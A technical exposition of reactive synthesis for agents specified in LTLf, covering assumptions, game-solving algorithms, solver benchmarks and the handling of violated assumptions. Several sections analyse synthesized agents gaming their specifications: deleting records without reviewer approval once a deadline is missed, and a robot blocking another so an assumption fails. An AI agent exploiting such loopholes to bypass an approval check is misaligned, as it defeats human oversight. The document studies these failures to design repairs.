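Any union of proper specifications is proper. Each behaviour in the union belongs to one of these specifications, so some environment strategy can produce it while enforcing that specification, and the same strategy enforces the union. This is why the core is the largest proper specification contained in Env.

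Intersections are less well behaved. A simplified version of the counterexample that Aminof and colleagues give uses these two assumptions:

- If the agent makes a request in round 1, the reviewer approves in round 1.
- The reviewer doesn't approve in round 1.

Each assumption is proper on its own, but together they require that the agent make no request in round 1, which the reviewer can't enforce. Designers usually write assumptions as a list, which stands for their intersection, so they need to check the consistency of the whole list as well as of each item.

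Proper specifications also avoid a problem with the strategy view. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent strategy can succeed under each of two assumptions and still fail under their union. In the deletion example, the two assumptions could be "if the agent ever deletes, the reviewer approves in every round" and "if the agent never deletes, the reviewer approves in every round". A reviewer who enforces either one must approve in round 1 if the agent does nothing then, so the cautious agent succeeds under both. But every behaviour satisfies at least one of the assumptions, so their union allows any reviewer, including one who is always silent.

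Whether a solution exists can even depend on the choice of view if the agent doesn't see everything. Suppose the agent can't see the reviewer's moves, and its task is to make a request in round 2 if and only if the reviewer approved in round 1. The assumption is that the reviewer approves in round 1 or the agent fails at this task. The reviewer can't know the agent's second move in advance, so it can enforce the assumption only by approving in round 1, and an agent that always makes a request in round 2 succeeds. The implication, by contrast, has no solution. Whatever the agent has decided to do in round 2, the reviewer can choose a move in round 1 that makes the task fail, which makes the assumption true and the implication false.

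All the assumptions that cause trouble here depend partly on what the agent will do later. Any non-empty assumption that refers only to the environment's moves is proper, and so are planning domains. For ordinary synthesis, testing for properness is mainly useful for catching mistakes, because a designer who writes an improper assumption has probably written something they didn't mean.

### Computing a missing assumption

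When an algorithm reports that a task is unrealizable, the designer may not know which assumption is missing. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a hardware circuit that must eventually grant every request, but must not issue a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends the cancel signal in every step, the circuit can never grant anything.

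One repair is to assume that the environment never cancels, but a circuit built on this assumption could ignore the cancel signal. A milder assumption is that the cancel signal is off at some step later than each request. This works, but it would fail if the step of the request itself also counted.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted to compute an assumption that makes the task realizable, that the environment can enforce, and that restricts the environment as little as possible. The last condition is the hard one. The obvious reading is that the assumption should be *weakest*, meaning that no larger set of behaviours would also make the task realizable.

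The deletion task has infinitely many weakest assumptions. *Ask first* fails in only one behaviour, {r}, {r}, {r}, …, so assuming that this behaviour doesn't happen is enough. No weaker assumption is enough, because the only weaker option is to assume nothing. An agent that waits without asking and deletes after the first approval also fails in only one behaviour, ∅, ∅, ∅, …, and excluding that one gives another weakest assumption. Every other pattern of requests gives one more. The union of any two of these assumptions contains every behaviour, which is the same as assuming nothing.

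Chatterjee and colleagues gave an example with two such rivals, and *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) proved that there can be infinitely many, even among assumptions that the environment can enforce. These assumptions are weak but oddly specific. If we exclude only the sequence {r}, {r}, {r}, …, an agent that enforces the implication must make a request in every round until the reviewer approves.

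According to Brenguier, choosing a weakest enforceable assumption amounts to choosing an agent strategy that no other strategy *dominates*, where a dominating strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. The designer can guide the choice by giving the algorithm an assumption to widen. For example, the algorithm can widen the assumption of prompt approval until it excludes only the behaviour in which the strategy *ask first* fails.

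Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by counting restrictions on the environment's moves instead of comparing sets of behaviours. Their method represents the task as a game with finitely many positions and has a safety step and a fairness step.

The safety step finds all positions from which the two players could still complete the task if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leads out of these positions. In the deletion task there are no such moves, since a later approval would still let the agent complete the task after any number of refusals. If we add the rule against deletions after round 10, the step prohibits the reviewer from refusing in round 9 when the agent has not yet deleted and has no unused approval. The reviewer can still refuse in each of the first eight rounds.

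This set of forbidden moves is the smallest that works from *every* position where joint success is possible. Chatterjee and colleagues also claimed that a single starting position has a unique smallest set, but Brenguier found a counterexample. Suppose the agent must send one request, either to a legal reviewer or to a security reviewer, and the task requires whoever receives it to approve at once. The agent can succeed if we assume only that the legal reviewer will approve, or only that the security reviewer will, and neither assumption is smaller than the other. The safety step requires both to approve, because it must also cover the positions where the agent has already asked one of them. Requiring both is more than the agent needs, but it lets the agent choose either reviewer.

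The fairness step handles environments that could postpone success forever. It selects some environment moves and assumes that if the game returns to a position infinitely often, the environment makes the selected moves there infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient selection is NP-hard, so the algorithm starts with all the environment's moves and removes them one at a time as long as the rest are sufficient. The result is locally minimal, meaning that no further move can be removed, but a different order of removal might have led to a smaller selection.

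For the deletion task, the algorithm ends up with a single move, which is one of these two:

- Approve after a request. The assumption is then that an agent that keeps making requests gets an approval at some time.
- Approve after a round without a request. The assumption is then that an agent that keeps silent gets an approval at some time.

Both selections are as small as possible, and the algorithm has no reason to prefer the sensible one.

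Anand and colleagues drop the minimality requirement and instead require the assumption to be *permissive*, meaning that it contains every behaviour that meets the task. They consider systems in which different teams design different parts, so an assumption about one part becomes an extra requirement on the team that builds it. If the assumption excludes some successful behaviours, the teams may miss the only solution that works for all the parts.

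Giving up minimality also makes the computation easier. The algorithm takes time at most proportional to n⁴ for a game with n positions. It groups the environment's moves, and the assumption requires only that if the game keeps returning to a group's positions, the environment makes a move from that group infinitely often. For the deletion task, one group contains the approvals after a request and the approvals after silence, so the assumption is that the reviewer doesn't refuse for ever while the agent waits. This excludes more behaviours than either of the locally minimal assumptions, but it doesn't restrict how the agent waits.

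All these methods compute what the environment would have to do for the agent to succeed, which may not be what it actually does. For an approval step there is a further problem. Any assumption that makes the deletion task realizable must exclude at least one behaviour in which the reviewer never approves, so it limits the reviewer's freedom to refuse for good. If the reviewer should have that freedom, the designer needs to change the task instead:

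∀(d → Y(¬d S a)) ∧ (∀¬a ∨ ∃d).

This requires the agent to obey the rule always, and to delete if the reviewer ever approves. *Ask first* enforces it without any assumption.

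## Computing a strategy that meets the task

A synthesis algorithm takes formulas for the task and the assumption, and returns either a strategy or the answer that none exists. For safety and reachability properties it has four steps:

1. Translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a prefix round by round and accepts or rejects it.
2. Run the automata side by side and treat their combined states as the positions of a game between the agent and the environment.
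3. Compute the **winning region**, the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that enforces its objective.
4. If the starting state is in the winning region, read off a strategy.

"Deterministic" means that each round leads from a state to exactly one next state. The game needs this because, in a nondeterministic automaton, the right next state can depend on what the environment does later, and the agent has to move before it knows that.

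### From formulas to a game

An automaton for the deletion rule, ∀(d → Y(¬d S a)), needs three states: no approval in hand, approval in hand, and rule broken. The last is a trap, because nothing repairs a breach. An automaton for the goal ∃d needs two states, before and after the first deletion. Together they have six pairs of states, but one pair can't occur, since the agent can't break the rule without deleting something. Five states remain:

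- **W**: no approval in hand, nothing deleted (the start)
- **A**: approval in hand, nothing deleted
- **W′**: no approval in hand, after a lawful deletion
- **A′**: approval in hand, after a lawful deletion
- **B**: rule broken

The next state depends on whether the agent deletes and whether the reviewer then approves. Requests don't affect it, because neither formula mentions r.

| State | Delete, approval | Delete, no approval | No deletion, approval | No deletion, no approval |
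|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | B | B | A | W |
| A | A′ | W′ | A | A |
| W′ | B | B | A′ | W′ |
| A′ | A′ | W′ | A′ | A′ |
| B | B | B | B | B |

Prefixes are non-empty, so there is no prefix to judge at the start of a safety game, but an automaton for φ normally rejects the empty sequence. Aminof and colleagues (2025) therefore add the starting state to the allowed states. This is correct only if no round leads back to a starting state that should be forbidden. For example, the smallest automaton for "the reviewer approves in the last round" has two states, one for each answer, and starts in the "no" state. If we allow that state, every state is allowed, and a reviewer who never approves appears to satisfy ∀a. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* by assuming that no round leads back to the starting state. We can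 always ensure this by adding a separate copy of that state.

### The controllable predecessor

Both kinds of game use the same basic operation. For a set E of states, the **controllable predecessor** Pre(E) is the set of states from which the agent can force the next state to be in E. If δ(q, m ∪ e) is the state that follows q when the agent plays m and the environment plays e, then

Pre(E) = {q : for some m in M_ag, every e in M_env gives δ(q, m ∪ e) ∈ E}.

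The quantifiers in "for some m, every e" follow the order of play, because the agent commits to its move before the environment responds. The environment's condition is "for every m, some e", because it sees the agent's move first.

In the deletion example, Pre({W′, A′}) = {A, W′, A′}. From A the agent can delete, from W′ it can choose not to delete, and from A′ any move works. W isn't included because deleting there leads to B and any other move leads to W or A.

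To solve a reachability game with goal states T, start from T and keep adding predecessors:

Z₀ = T, Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∪ Pre(Zᵢ).

After i steps, Zᵢ contains the states from which the agent can force a visit to T within i rounds. To solve a safety game with allowed states T, start from T and keep removing states that the agent can't hold:

Z₀ = T, Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∩ Pre(Zᵢ).

Here Zᵢ contains the states from which the agent can remain in T for at least i more rounds. Each computation stops when a step changes nothing, which happens after at most as many steps as there are states. The reachability computation ends at a *least fixed point*, the smallest set that contains T and all its own controllable predecessors. The safety computation ends at a *greatest fixed point*, the largest subset of T in which the agent can stay forever.

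### Not yet violated, or able to stay safe

The computation for the deletion rule's safety game stops after one iteration. The allowed states are W, A, W′ and A′, and from each of them the agent can avoid B by not deleting. So Z₁ = Z₀, and the winning region is every state except B.

A safety rule usually allows some states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking it. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at one cell per round and must never hit it. In each round the agent either drives on or brakes, and a braking vehicle still moves one cell before it stops. If the vehicle is still moving in the cell next to the wall, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but it will hit the wall whichever move the agent chooses. The agent should have braked one cell earlier.

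Now suppose the road may be icy, so that the environment decides whether a braking vehicle moves one cell or two. If we number the cells by their distance from the wall, the computation goes as follows:

| Step | Moving positions removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | driving on and braking both hit the wall |
| 2 | cell 2 | driving on leads to cell 1, and braking may slide into the wall |
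| 3 | none | from cell 3, braking stops the vehicle in cell 2 or cell 1 |

The first step keeps cell 2, since the agent can avoid the wall for one more round by driving on to cell 1. The second step removes cell 2 because cell 1 has already been removed. A prefix that ends with the vehicle moving in cell 2 is system bad, because the agent can't guarantee that the vehicle will stop in time. It isn't a bad prefix, because the vehicle could still stop in time on a dry road. According to Kupferman, the system must stay in an allowed region from which the environment can't force it out.

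The winning region of a safety game also determines every strategy that enforces the rule. A strategy that starts in the region enforces the rule exactly when it never makes a move that might leave the region. In the deletion example, such a strategy can make any move in A and A′, and any move without a deletion in W and W′. The algorithm can therefore postpone the choice among these strategies, which is useful if the agent also has a goal.

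### Safety first, then the goal

For a task ∃φ₁ ∧ ∀φ₂, Aminof and colleagues solve the safety game first. They then add a *sink*, a state with no way out, and redirect every move that leaves the safety game's winning region to that state. Finally, they solve the reachability game on the resulting graph.

In the deletion example, the safe region is {W, A, W′, A′} and the goal states are W′ and A′:

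- Z₀ = {W′, A′}
- Z₁ = {A, W′, A′}
- Z₂ = Z₁

The computation stops without reaching W. The agent may not delete in W, and if it does anything else, the reviewer can keep the game in W by withholding approval. Since the game starts in W, the algorithm reports that the task is unrealizable.

Solving the two games separately and intersecting their winning regions would give the wrong answer. The intersection would contain W, because the agent can follow the rule by not deleting and reach the goal by deleting at once, but no strategy from W does both.

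Solving the reachability game first doesn't work either, because an agent can stay in the winning region without ever reaching the goal. For example, an agent in A can put off the deletion forever without leaving {A, W′, A′}. So, unlike in a safety game, the region and its permitted moves don't represent the successful strategies.

To avoid such delays, the agent chooses its move by the step at which the current state entered the computation. If that step was i + 1, the agent makes a move that forces the next state into Zᵢ, so each round brings it at least one step closer to the goal. Once there, it only has to stay in the safe region.

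The combined strategy that Aminof and colleagues define has a gap at the goal states. It uses the reachability strategy throughout the reachability game's winning region, which includes those states. But they let the reachability strategy make an arbitrary move in a goal state, because the reachability game is already won there. In W′, that move might be a second deletion without approval. An implementation that followed the definition literally could therefore return an agent that completes its goal and then breaks its rule. The definition is easy to fix, because their proof describes the right strategy, which switches to the safety strategy at the goal.

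### Making the start winnable

To check the assumption of prompt approval, ∀(Yr → (a ∨ Ya)), the game's state must record whether the agent made a request in the last round that the reviewer didn't approve in the same round. This splits W into two states: W itself, with no such request, and **W₁**, in which a request is waiting and the reviewer must approve now. The other states split in the same way, but the table below omits those splits because they don't affect who wins.

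If the reviewer breaks the assumption, the game moves to a sink, ⊥, which counts as a success for the agent. The reachability game within the safe region now runs for three steps:

| Step | States added | What the agent does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | W′, A′, ⊥ | nothing more to reach |
| 1 | A | deletes, which leads to W′, A′ or ⊥ |
| 2 | W₁ | waits; an approval leads to A, and silence leads to ⊥ |
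| 3 | W | makes a request; an approval leads to A, and silence leads to W₁ |

W is now in the winning region, so the task is realizable. The moves in the table form a strategy in which the agent asks, waits and then deletes. This is the same as *ask first*, except that the agent does not need to repeat its request while it waits. The step number also shows that the deletion happens within three rounds.

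The algorithm, including its deletion rule, places no requirement on what the agent does at ⊥.

### Seven algorithms for twelve cases

The three forms of task, each with no assumption or with an assumption in one of the same forms, make twelve cases. Aminof and colleagues solve them with seven algorithms, which they number as follows:

| Assumption | Task ∃φ | Task ∀φ | Task ∃φ ∧ ∀ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
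| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ∀φ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| ∃φ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ∃φ ∧ ∀ψ | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Algorithms 1 and 2 are the plain reachability and safety games, and Algorithm 3 is the combination in which safety comes first.

Algorithms 4 to 6 begin by solving a safety game in which the *environment* tries to satisfy the assumption. They redirect every move that leaves the environment's winning region to a sink state, and then solve the agent's game. The sink counts as a goal state in a reachability game and as an allowed state in a safety game. Algorithm 6, which handles the deletion task under prompt approval, thus solves the environment's safety game, then the agent's safety game, and then the agent's reachability game.

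Both violations and pending histories lead to the sink. After a pending history, the environment can no longer guarantee the assumption on its own. Under the assumption "if the agent ever deletes, the reviewer approves in every round", one round without approval is enough to reach the sink. The cautious agent, which then does nothing forever, therefore wins the game that Algorithm 6 solves, although it doesn't enforce the implication.

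These three algorithms treat an assumption as a set of environment strategies, whereas Algorithm 7 treats it as a set of behaviours and solves the implication. Aminof and colleagues prefer the direct method where it works because it discards part of the game early and leaves a smaller game to solve. Algorithm 7 could handle all twelve cases, but it is much more complicated.

The direct method doesn't work for reachability assumptions, because no prefix violates an assumption like ∃a and there is no particular move to send to a sink. Nor does a region with permitted moves represent the environment strategies that enforce it, since a reviewer can put off an approval just as an agent can put off a deletion. For an assumption ∀φ₁ ∧ ∃φ₂ and a task ∃φ₃ ∧ ∀φ₄, Algorithm 7 therefore works with the implication, which amounts to

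∃¬φ₁ ∨ ∀¬φ₂ ∨ (∃φ₃ ∧ ∀φ₄).

It finds the agent's winning states in four stages:

1. Find the states from which the agent can force a violation of ∀φ₁, and set them aside as won.
2. In the rest of the game, find the states from which the agent can prevent φ₂ for ever.
3. Find the states from which the agent can complete its own task.
4. Find the states from which the agent can hold its position. This means that it keeps its own rule while φ₂ has not yet come true, and that any departure from this situation leads to a state where it can win.

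Under the assumption of eventual approval, ∃a, the agent can complete the deletion task from A, W′ and A′. In W it can neither delete lawfully nor stop the reviewer from approving, but it can wait without deleting. Either the game then stays in W forever, which makes the assumption false, or the reviewer approves and the game moves to A. The agent therefore wins from W in both cases. The fourth stage is a safety computation, so it gives no limit on the number of rounds, unlike the table for prompt approval.

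Algorithm 7 also has to record whether the agent has already met its goal, because an automaton for φ₃ determines only whether the current prefix satisfies φ₃. For example, an automaton for "the last round contains a deletion" is in the same state after {r, a}, {d}, ∅ as after {r, a}, ∅, ∅. Algorithm 7 therefore adds a flag that changes from "no" to "yes" at the first success and never changes back.

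The flag affects the result if the agent meets its goal before it can guarantee the rest of its task. Suppose the task requires a request from the agent in round 1 and an approval from the reviewer in round 2, and the assumption is that the reviewer approves in round 2. After making the request, the agent has met its goal but can't guarantee the approval, so it hasn't completed the task. If the reviewer then approves, the agent succeeds, whereas an agent that had made no request would fail. An automaton for "this is round 1 and it contains a request" rejects the two-round prefix whether or not the agent made the request, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

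In the five-state game, the primes on W′ and A′ serve as the flag. Hausmann and colleagues build the same memory into every automaton for ∃φ by making its accepting states traps, so that a success is permanent. They note that this adds no states.

### Where the time goes

The first step, translating into deterministic automata, takes the most computation. An LTLf formula of length n has a nondeterministic automaton with at most exponentially many states in n. To make it deterministic, the algorithm has to track the set of states the nondeterministic automaton might be in. N states have 2^N subsets, so the deterministic automaton can have doubly exponentially many states in n. The remaining steps take time polynomial in the size of the deterministic automata.

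For LTLf formulas, all twelve cases are 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that they can be solved in doubly exponential time and are as hard as any problem that can. For backward-looking formulas, like those in the deletion example, the deterministic automaton is at most singly exponential in size and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Rewriting an LTLf formula as a backward-looking one may not help, though, because the result may be exponentially longer.

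Earlier work had proved the lower bound for goals ∃φ. Aminof and colleagues extend it to safety tasks by swapping the players. The agent cannot enforce ∃φ exactly when the environment can enforce ∀¬φ, so deciding whether the environment can enforce a safety property is equally hard. Giving the agent the environment's facts turns this into a question about an agent. But the environment had the advantage of moving second, so the proof compensates by having the other player announce its moves one round ahead.

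These are worst cases, and the automata are often smaller in practice. Aminof and colleagues cite experiments in which making an automaton deterministic usually caused only polynomial growth. They also note that the automata stay polynomial in size for all the patterns of DECLARE, a language of rule templates for business processes. According to Hausmann and colleagues, the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the nondeterministic one.

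The number of possible rounds is a separate obstacle. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a round has 2²⁰ outcomes, or about a million, so a table like the one for the deletion example is infeasible. Solvers instead store the transitions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs representing functions of yes-or-no variables, and compute Pre for whole sets of states at once.

Another way to save work is to avoid building the full automaton. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver, Cosy, that exploits the fact that many specifications are long conjunctions of short formulas. Cosy first solves the game for each part separately. If the agent can't achieve one part, it can't achieve the whole, so the solver stops. Otherwise, Cosy merges the lost states of each game into one, minimises what is left and combines the parts step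 by step. The safety-first method similarly discards lost states before solving the rest of the task.

Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380 LTLf problems, with 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory for each, while the four other solvers solved between 2,169 and 3,000. The advantage comes mostly from recognising unrealizable tasks. Cosy solved 1,590 of the 1,689 problems that split into parts, and in 1,031 of these a single part was unrealizable on its own. Among the realizable problems from the random and pattern collections, Cosy solved 388 and a solver that works on the whole formula solved 391. Cosy did much better on problems based on the game of Nim, solving 39 while the next best solver solved 20. But 3,200 of the 3,380 problems are randomly generated, so the totals are weak evidence of how the solvers would perform on specifications that engineers write.

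### One algorithm for all obligations

The twelve cases don't include conditional tasks, and Aminof and colleagues left obligation properties in general to future work. De Giacomo and colleagues solve the general case in their April 2026 paper on obligations. Their method also covers the twelve cases, because the implication from an assumption to a task is an obligation property when both have the forms above.

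The construction starts with an automaton for each φ. For ∃φ it turns the accepting states into traps, and for ∀φ the rejecting states. It then runs these automata in parallel, and a combined state is accepting if the accept or reject results of the separate automata make the whole formula true. For the deletion task, this gives the five states again, with W′ and A′ accepting.

The result is a **weak automaton**. Two states belong to the same group if the game can go from each to the other, and an automaton is weak if every group consists entirely of accepting states or entirely of rejecting ones. A behaviour can't return to a group it has left, so it eventually stays in one group for ever. The automaton accepts the behaviour if that group is accepting.

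The groups in the deletion example are {W}, {A}, {W′, A′} and {B}. The algorithm starts with groups that have no exits and works backwards. In an accepting group, the agent wins if it can stay there forever or reach a state already known to be winning. In a rejecting group, it must reach such a state.

| Group | Accepting? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {B} | no | lost: there is no way out |
| {W′, A′} | yes | won: the agent can stay by deleting only in A′ |
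| {A} | no | won: the agent can delete and reach {W′, A′} |
| {W} | no | lost: the reviewer can keep the game in W |

This method finds the same winning region as before without solving a separate safety game. Because the algorithm processes each group only once, the number of operations on sets of states is linear in the size of the game. Constructing the automaton can still take doubly exponential time for LTLf formulas, so the worst case for obligations is the same as for a single LTLf goal.

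De Giacomo and colleagues also tried three methods that take quadratic time in the worst case. Two are standard algorithms for more general games. The third is new and alternates between the two basic computations. It finds the states from which the agent can stay among accepting states, then the states from which it can reach those, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

### How the solvers compare

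The main competitor was a solver by Hausmann and colleagues for the full logic LTLf+. It uses *Emerson–Lei games*, whose winning conditions are Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence conditions. Because the solver treats every safety or reachability component as a condition of this kind, it solves a harder problem than it needs to.

Hausmann and colleagues had already tried to avoid this with a second solver that splits the game by which safety and reachability components the behaviour has settled so far. For a game with n states, m moves and k recurrence or persistence components, it needs time of order m · k! · nᵏ, regardless of the number of safety and reachability components. In an obligation k is 0, so the time is of order m. But in practice the Emerson–Lei solver was faster on conjunctions of reachability goals, because the second solver had to solve a separate game for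 every combination of goals met so far.

De Giacomo and colleagues ran their tests on a MacBook Air with an M4 chip, using 12 GB of memory and a limit of ten minutes per problem. They used several families of formulas, each of which grows with a size parameter:

| Family | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Binary counter that should reach its maximum | all solvers take nearly the same time, most of it for building automata |
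| Conjunctions of reachability goals | the Emerson–Lei solver and the new quadratic methods beat an ordinary LTLf solver |
| Other conjunctions and disjunctions | the quadratic methods do about as well as the Emerson–Lei solver |
| "If aᵢ ever happens, eᵢ happens at some time", for many i | the standard quadratic methods are well ahead of the Emerson–Lei solver |

The linear-time algorithm has the best theoretical bound but did worst on most of the problems. The implementation has to convert the transitions into one large diagram to find the groups, and that diagram often grew too big to build. De Giacomo and colleagues blame the data format of the tool they extended and plan to try another.

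De Giacomo and colleagues' methods beat the LTLf solver because they translated each goal separately, while the solver received the conjunction as one long formula. When the researchers gave their own methods a single formula too, the advantage disappeared. The comparison therefore supports their conclusion that obligations are about as easy to handle as LTLf goals, but it doesn't show that obligations are easier.

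All the test formulas are realizable, and the winning strategies are trivial. In the conjunctions and disjunctions, the agent wins by making all its own facts true in every round. In the implications, it wins by making every eᵢ true once. The counter formula is even easier to satisfy, because it requires the counter to reach its maximum only if the agent increments it in every round. The agent can therefore win by not incrementing it in round 1. These tests measure how well the solvers handle large automata and many components, rather than tasks that require an agent to plan around its environment.

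## What the agent does when an assumption is false

Under prompt approval, a request in round 1 obliges the reviewer to approve by the end of round 2. Suppose the agent makes the request and the reviewer does nothing. The two-round prefix {r}, ∅ is bad for the assumption, so it is good for the implication Env → Task, which is now true whatever comes next. The agent can go on with

{r}, ∅, {d}, {d}, {d}, …

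and empty the database without a single approval.

A strategy can do this when the reviewer is late, and otherwise wait for approval and delete once. Such a strategy enforces the implication. It also enforces the task under the assumption, because that definition covers only reviewers who keep to the assumption. So treating the assumption as a set of strategies instead of a set of behaviours doesn't help.

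An algorithm can return such a strategy, though it doesn't have to. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant two kinds of request immediately but never both at once, under the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they do so even once, the specification allows the system to ignore every request from then on, and a tool that looks for the smallest circuit could well produce a system that does this. Another of their examples is a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which may stop serving planes altogether when there are more.

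In the deletion example, the agent didn't need the reviewer's help to obey the prohibition. The designer added the assumption to make the goal achievable, but the implication made the prohibition depend on the assumption too.

Many synthesis tools use a format called GR(1), in which the assumption and the guarantee are each a conjunction of safety and recurrence properties. The usual algorithm is slightly stricter than the plain implication because, as Bloem and colleagues explain, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This prevents an agent from deleting early because it expects the reviewer to miss a deadline later. Once the reviewer has missed a deadline, the agent is as free as it would be under the plain implication.

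### Keeping the rule unconditional

The repair is to take the rule out of the implication. Write ρ for the formula in the rule, γ for the one in the goal and ε for the one in the assumption. The implication is ∀ε → (∀ρ ∧ ∃γ), and the repaired task is

∀ρ ∧ (∀ε → ∃γ).

Since ¬∀ε = ∃¬ε and "or" can move inside ∃, this simplifies:

∀ρ ∧ (∀ε → ∃γ) = ∀ρ ∧ (∃¬ε ∨ ∃γ) = ∀ρ ∧ ∃(¬ε ∨ γ).

The right-hand side is an ordinary task with one rule, one goal and no assumption, so the safety-first algorithm can solve it. For the deletion agent under prompt approval it is

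∀(d → Y(¬d S a)) ∧ ∃(d ∨ (Yr ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬Ya)).

The agent must always obey the rule, and at some time either it deletes a record or the reviewer misses a deadline.

The game is almost the same as the earlier one for prompt approval. Where a missed deadline used to lead to the sink ⊥, it now leads to a state V, in which the agent has no approval in hand and has deleted nothing. V counts as a goal state, but the rule still applies there, and deleting leads to B. The safety game removes B, and the reachability game then adds A, W₁ and W in three steps, as before. The starting state W is in the winning region, so the agent loses nothing against a punctual reviewer. The two specifications differ only once the reviewer is late:

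| Behaviour | Env → Task | Repaired task |
|---|---|---|
| {r}, ∅, {d}, ∅, … (deletes without approval) | satisfied | violated |
| {r}, ∅, {a}, {d}, ∅, … (uses a late approval) | satisfied | satisfied |
| {r}, ∅, {a}, ∅, ∅, … (ignores a late approval) | satisfied | satisfied |

The last row shows a weakness. The repaired task protects the records, but it still lets the agent give up on its goal after one missed deadline, even if the reviewer approves one round later.

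The repair also fails if the agent needs the assumption to keep the rule. Suppose the vehicle that must never hit a wall also has to stop in the last cell before the wall, and can't start again once it has stopped. On a dry road it can brake in cell 2 and stop in cell 1, but on ice the same move takes it into the wall. If the designer assumes a dry road, the original task is realizable but the repaired task isn't, because braking in cell 2 could break the rule and braking earlier misses the goal. The designer can therefore guarantee the goal only by relying on a dry road to keep the rule.

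### When no prefix refutes the assumption

If the assumption is a reachability property ∃ε, its complement is ∀¬ε, and the repaired task becomes

∀ρ ∧ (∀¬ε ∨ ∃γ).

This is an obligation property, so it needs the more general algorithm. When the assumption is eventual approval, ∃a, the property is the task suggested earlier for a reviewer who should be free to refuse permanently. The agent must always obey the rule, and must delete if the reviewer ever approves.

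For eventual approval, though, the repair doesn't change which strategies succeed. If a strategy ever deleted unlawfully, the reviewer could approve in the next round, making the assumption true after the rule had been broken. Any strategy that enforces the original implication therefore never deletes unlawfully. The agent is never released from its task, because no prefix refutes ∃a. An assumption with a deadline, such as "approve by round 10", can be refuted, so there the repair can change which strategies succeed.

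### Winning by breaking the assumption

So far the reviewer has broken the assumption unprompted, but an agent can also satisfy an implication by *making* the assumption false. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) found that a standard tool did this in a six-cell maze. A robot has to visit two corners again and again, crossing a narrow middle passage each time it goes from one to the other. A second robot could block the passage, so the designer assumes that the second robot visits the other two corners again and again.

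The tool, slugs, returned a strategy in which the first robot blocks the second, rather than the sensible one of waiting for it to clear the passage and then crossing. When the second robot moves to the upper part of the maze, the first drives to the lower corner that the second must revisit and stays there permanently. The second robot can no longer make its visits, so the assumption is false and the first robot satisfies its specification without doing its task.

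This assumption would fail the consistency condition, because the second robot can't guarantee its visits against a robot that blocks it. But the assumption is reasonable for a robot that nobody obstructs, so Majumdar and colleagues keep it and restrict the agent instead. After every prefix that the agent's strategy can produce, the environment must still have some way to satisfy the assumption while the agent continues with the same strategy. They call such strategies *non-conflicting*.

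Like non-interference, this requirement isn't a property, because whether a behaviour meets it depends on which other behaviours the strategy allows. No extra formula in the task can express it, so the algorithm has to change. Their algorithm nests four fixed-point computations instead of the usual three for GR(1), but its worst-case running time is still quadratic in the size of the game.

Requiring an agent to be non-conflicting can be worse than letting a badly written assumption fail. The conscientious reviewer, for example, is assumed to approve infinitely often, but never while an earlier approval is unused. If the agent leaves an approval unused forever, the reviewer can't approve again and the assumption fails. A non-conflicting agent can't cause that failure, so it must be willing to keep deleting records forever, even though its goal asks for only one deletion.

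### Degrading gracefully

According to Bloem and colleagues, a good system should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, meet them as well as possible when they don't, keep trying when success is possible but not certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. They surveyed the methods available in 2014 and found none that did all four.

Robust synthesis addresses the second demand by keeping the system's failures in proportion to the environment's. It measures how badly each side has failed, for instance by counting the rounds in which a safety property is violated, and limits the ratio of the system's failures to the environment's. A small lapse by the environment then excuses only a small lapse by the system. That makes sense for a flight controller that responds a little late when there are too many planes. Applied to the deletion rule, though, it could allow the agent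 one unapproved deletion for each missed deadline, which nobody would want. Prohibitions of this kind should hold even when the environment violates its assumptions, as in the repaired task.

Another method, k-resilience, requires the system to meet its guarantees in full as long as no more than k violations of the safety assumptions occur between stretches of good behaviour long enough for the system to recover. This suits an agent whose reviewer is sometimes late. Bloem and colleagues point out that the method only enlarges the set of environments the system can handle and does not help with the rest.

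A designer can also rewrite the specification after the first violation. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) weaken the assumption until it fits what happened, then weaken the guarantees only as far as needed to make the task realizable again. Their main example is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus. It must not grant access while the bus is locked, and the designer has assumed that the bus is never locked. When a lock occurs, an earlier method deletes both the assumption and the prohibition, so the new controller ignores the lock. A better repair assumes only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. The arbiter can then meet all the guarantees by waiting for the bus to unlock. Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that preserve every original guarantee in all their case studies.

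However, one recommended repair for the arbiter keeps every guarantee in the specification but can still let the arbiter violate one. It weakens the assumption to "whenever the arbiter has granted access, the bus is unlocked", which is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter never grants access to a locked bus. If the arbiter moves after the environment, as is usual in reactive synthesis, it can grant access to a locked bus and make both the assumption and the guarantee false at the same moment. The specification is still satisfied, because it requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions do.

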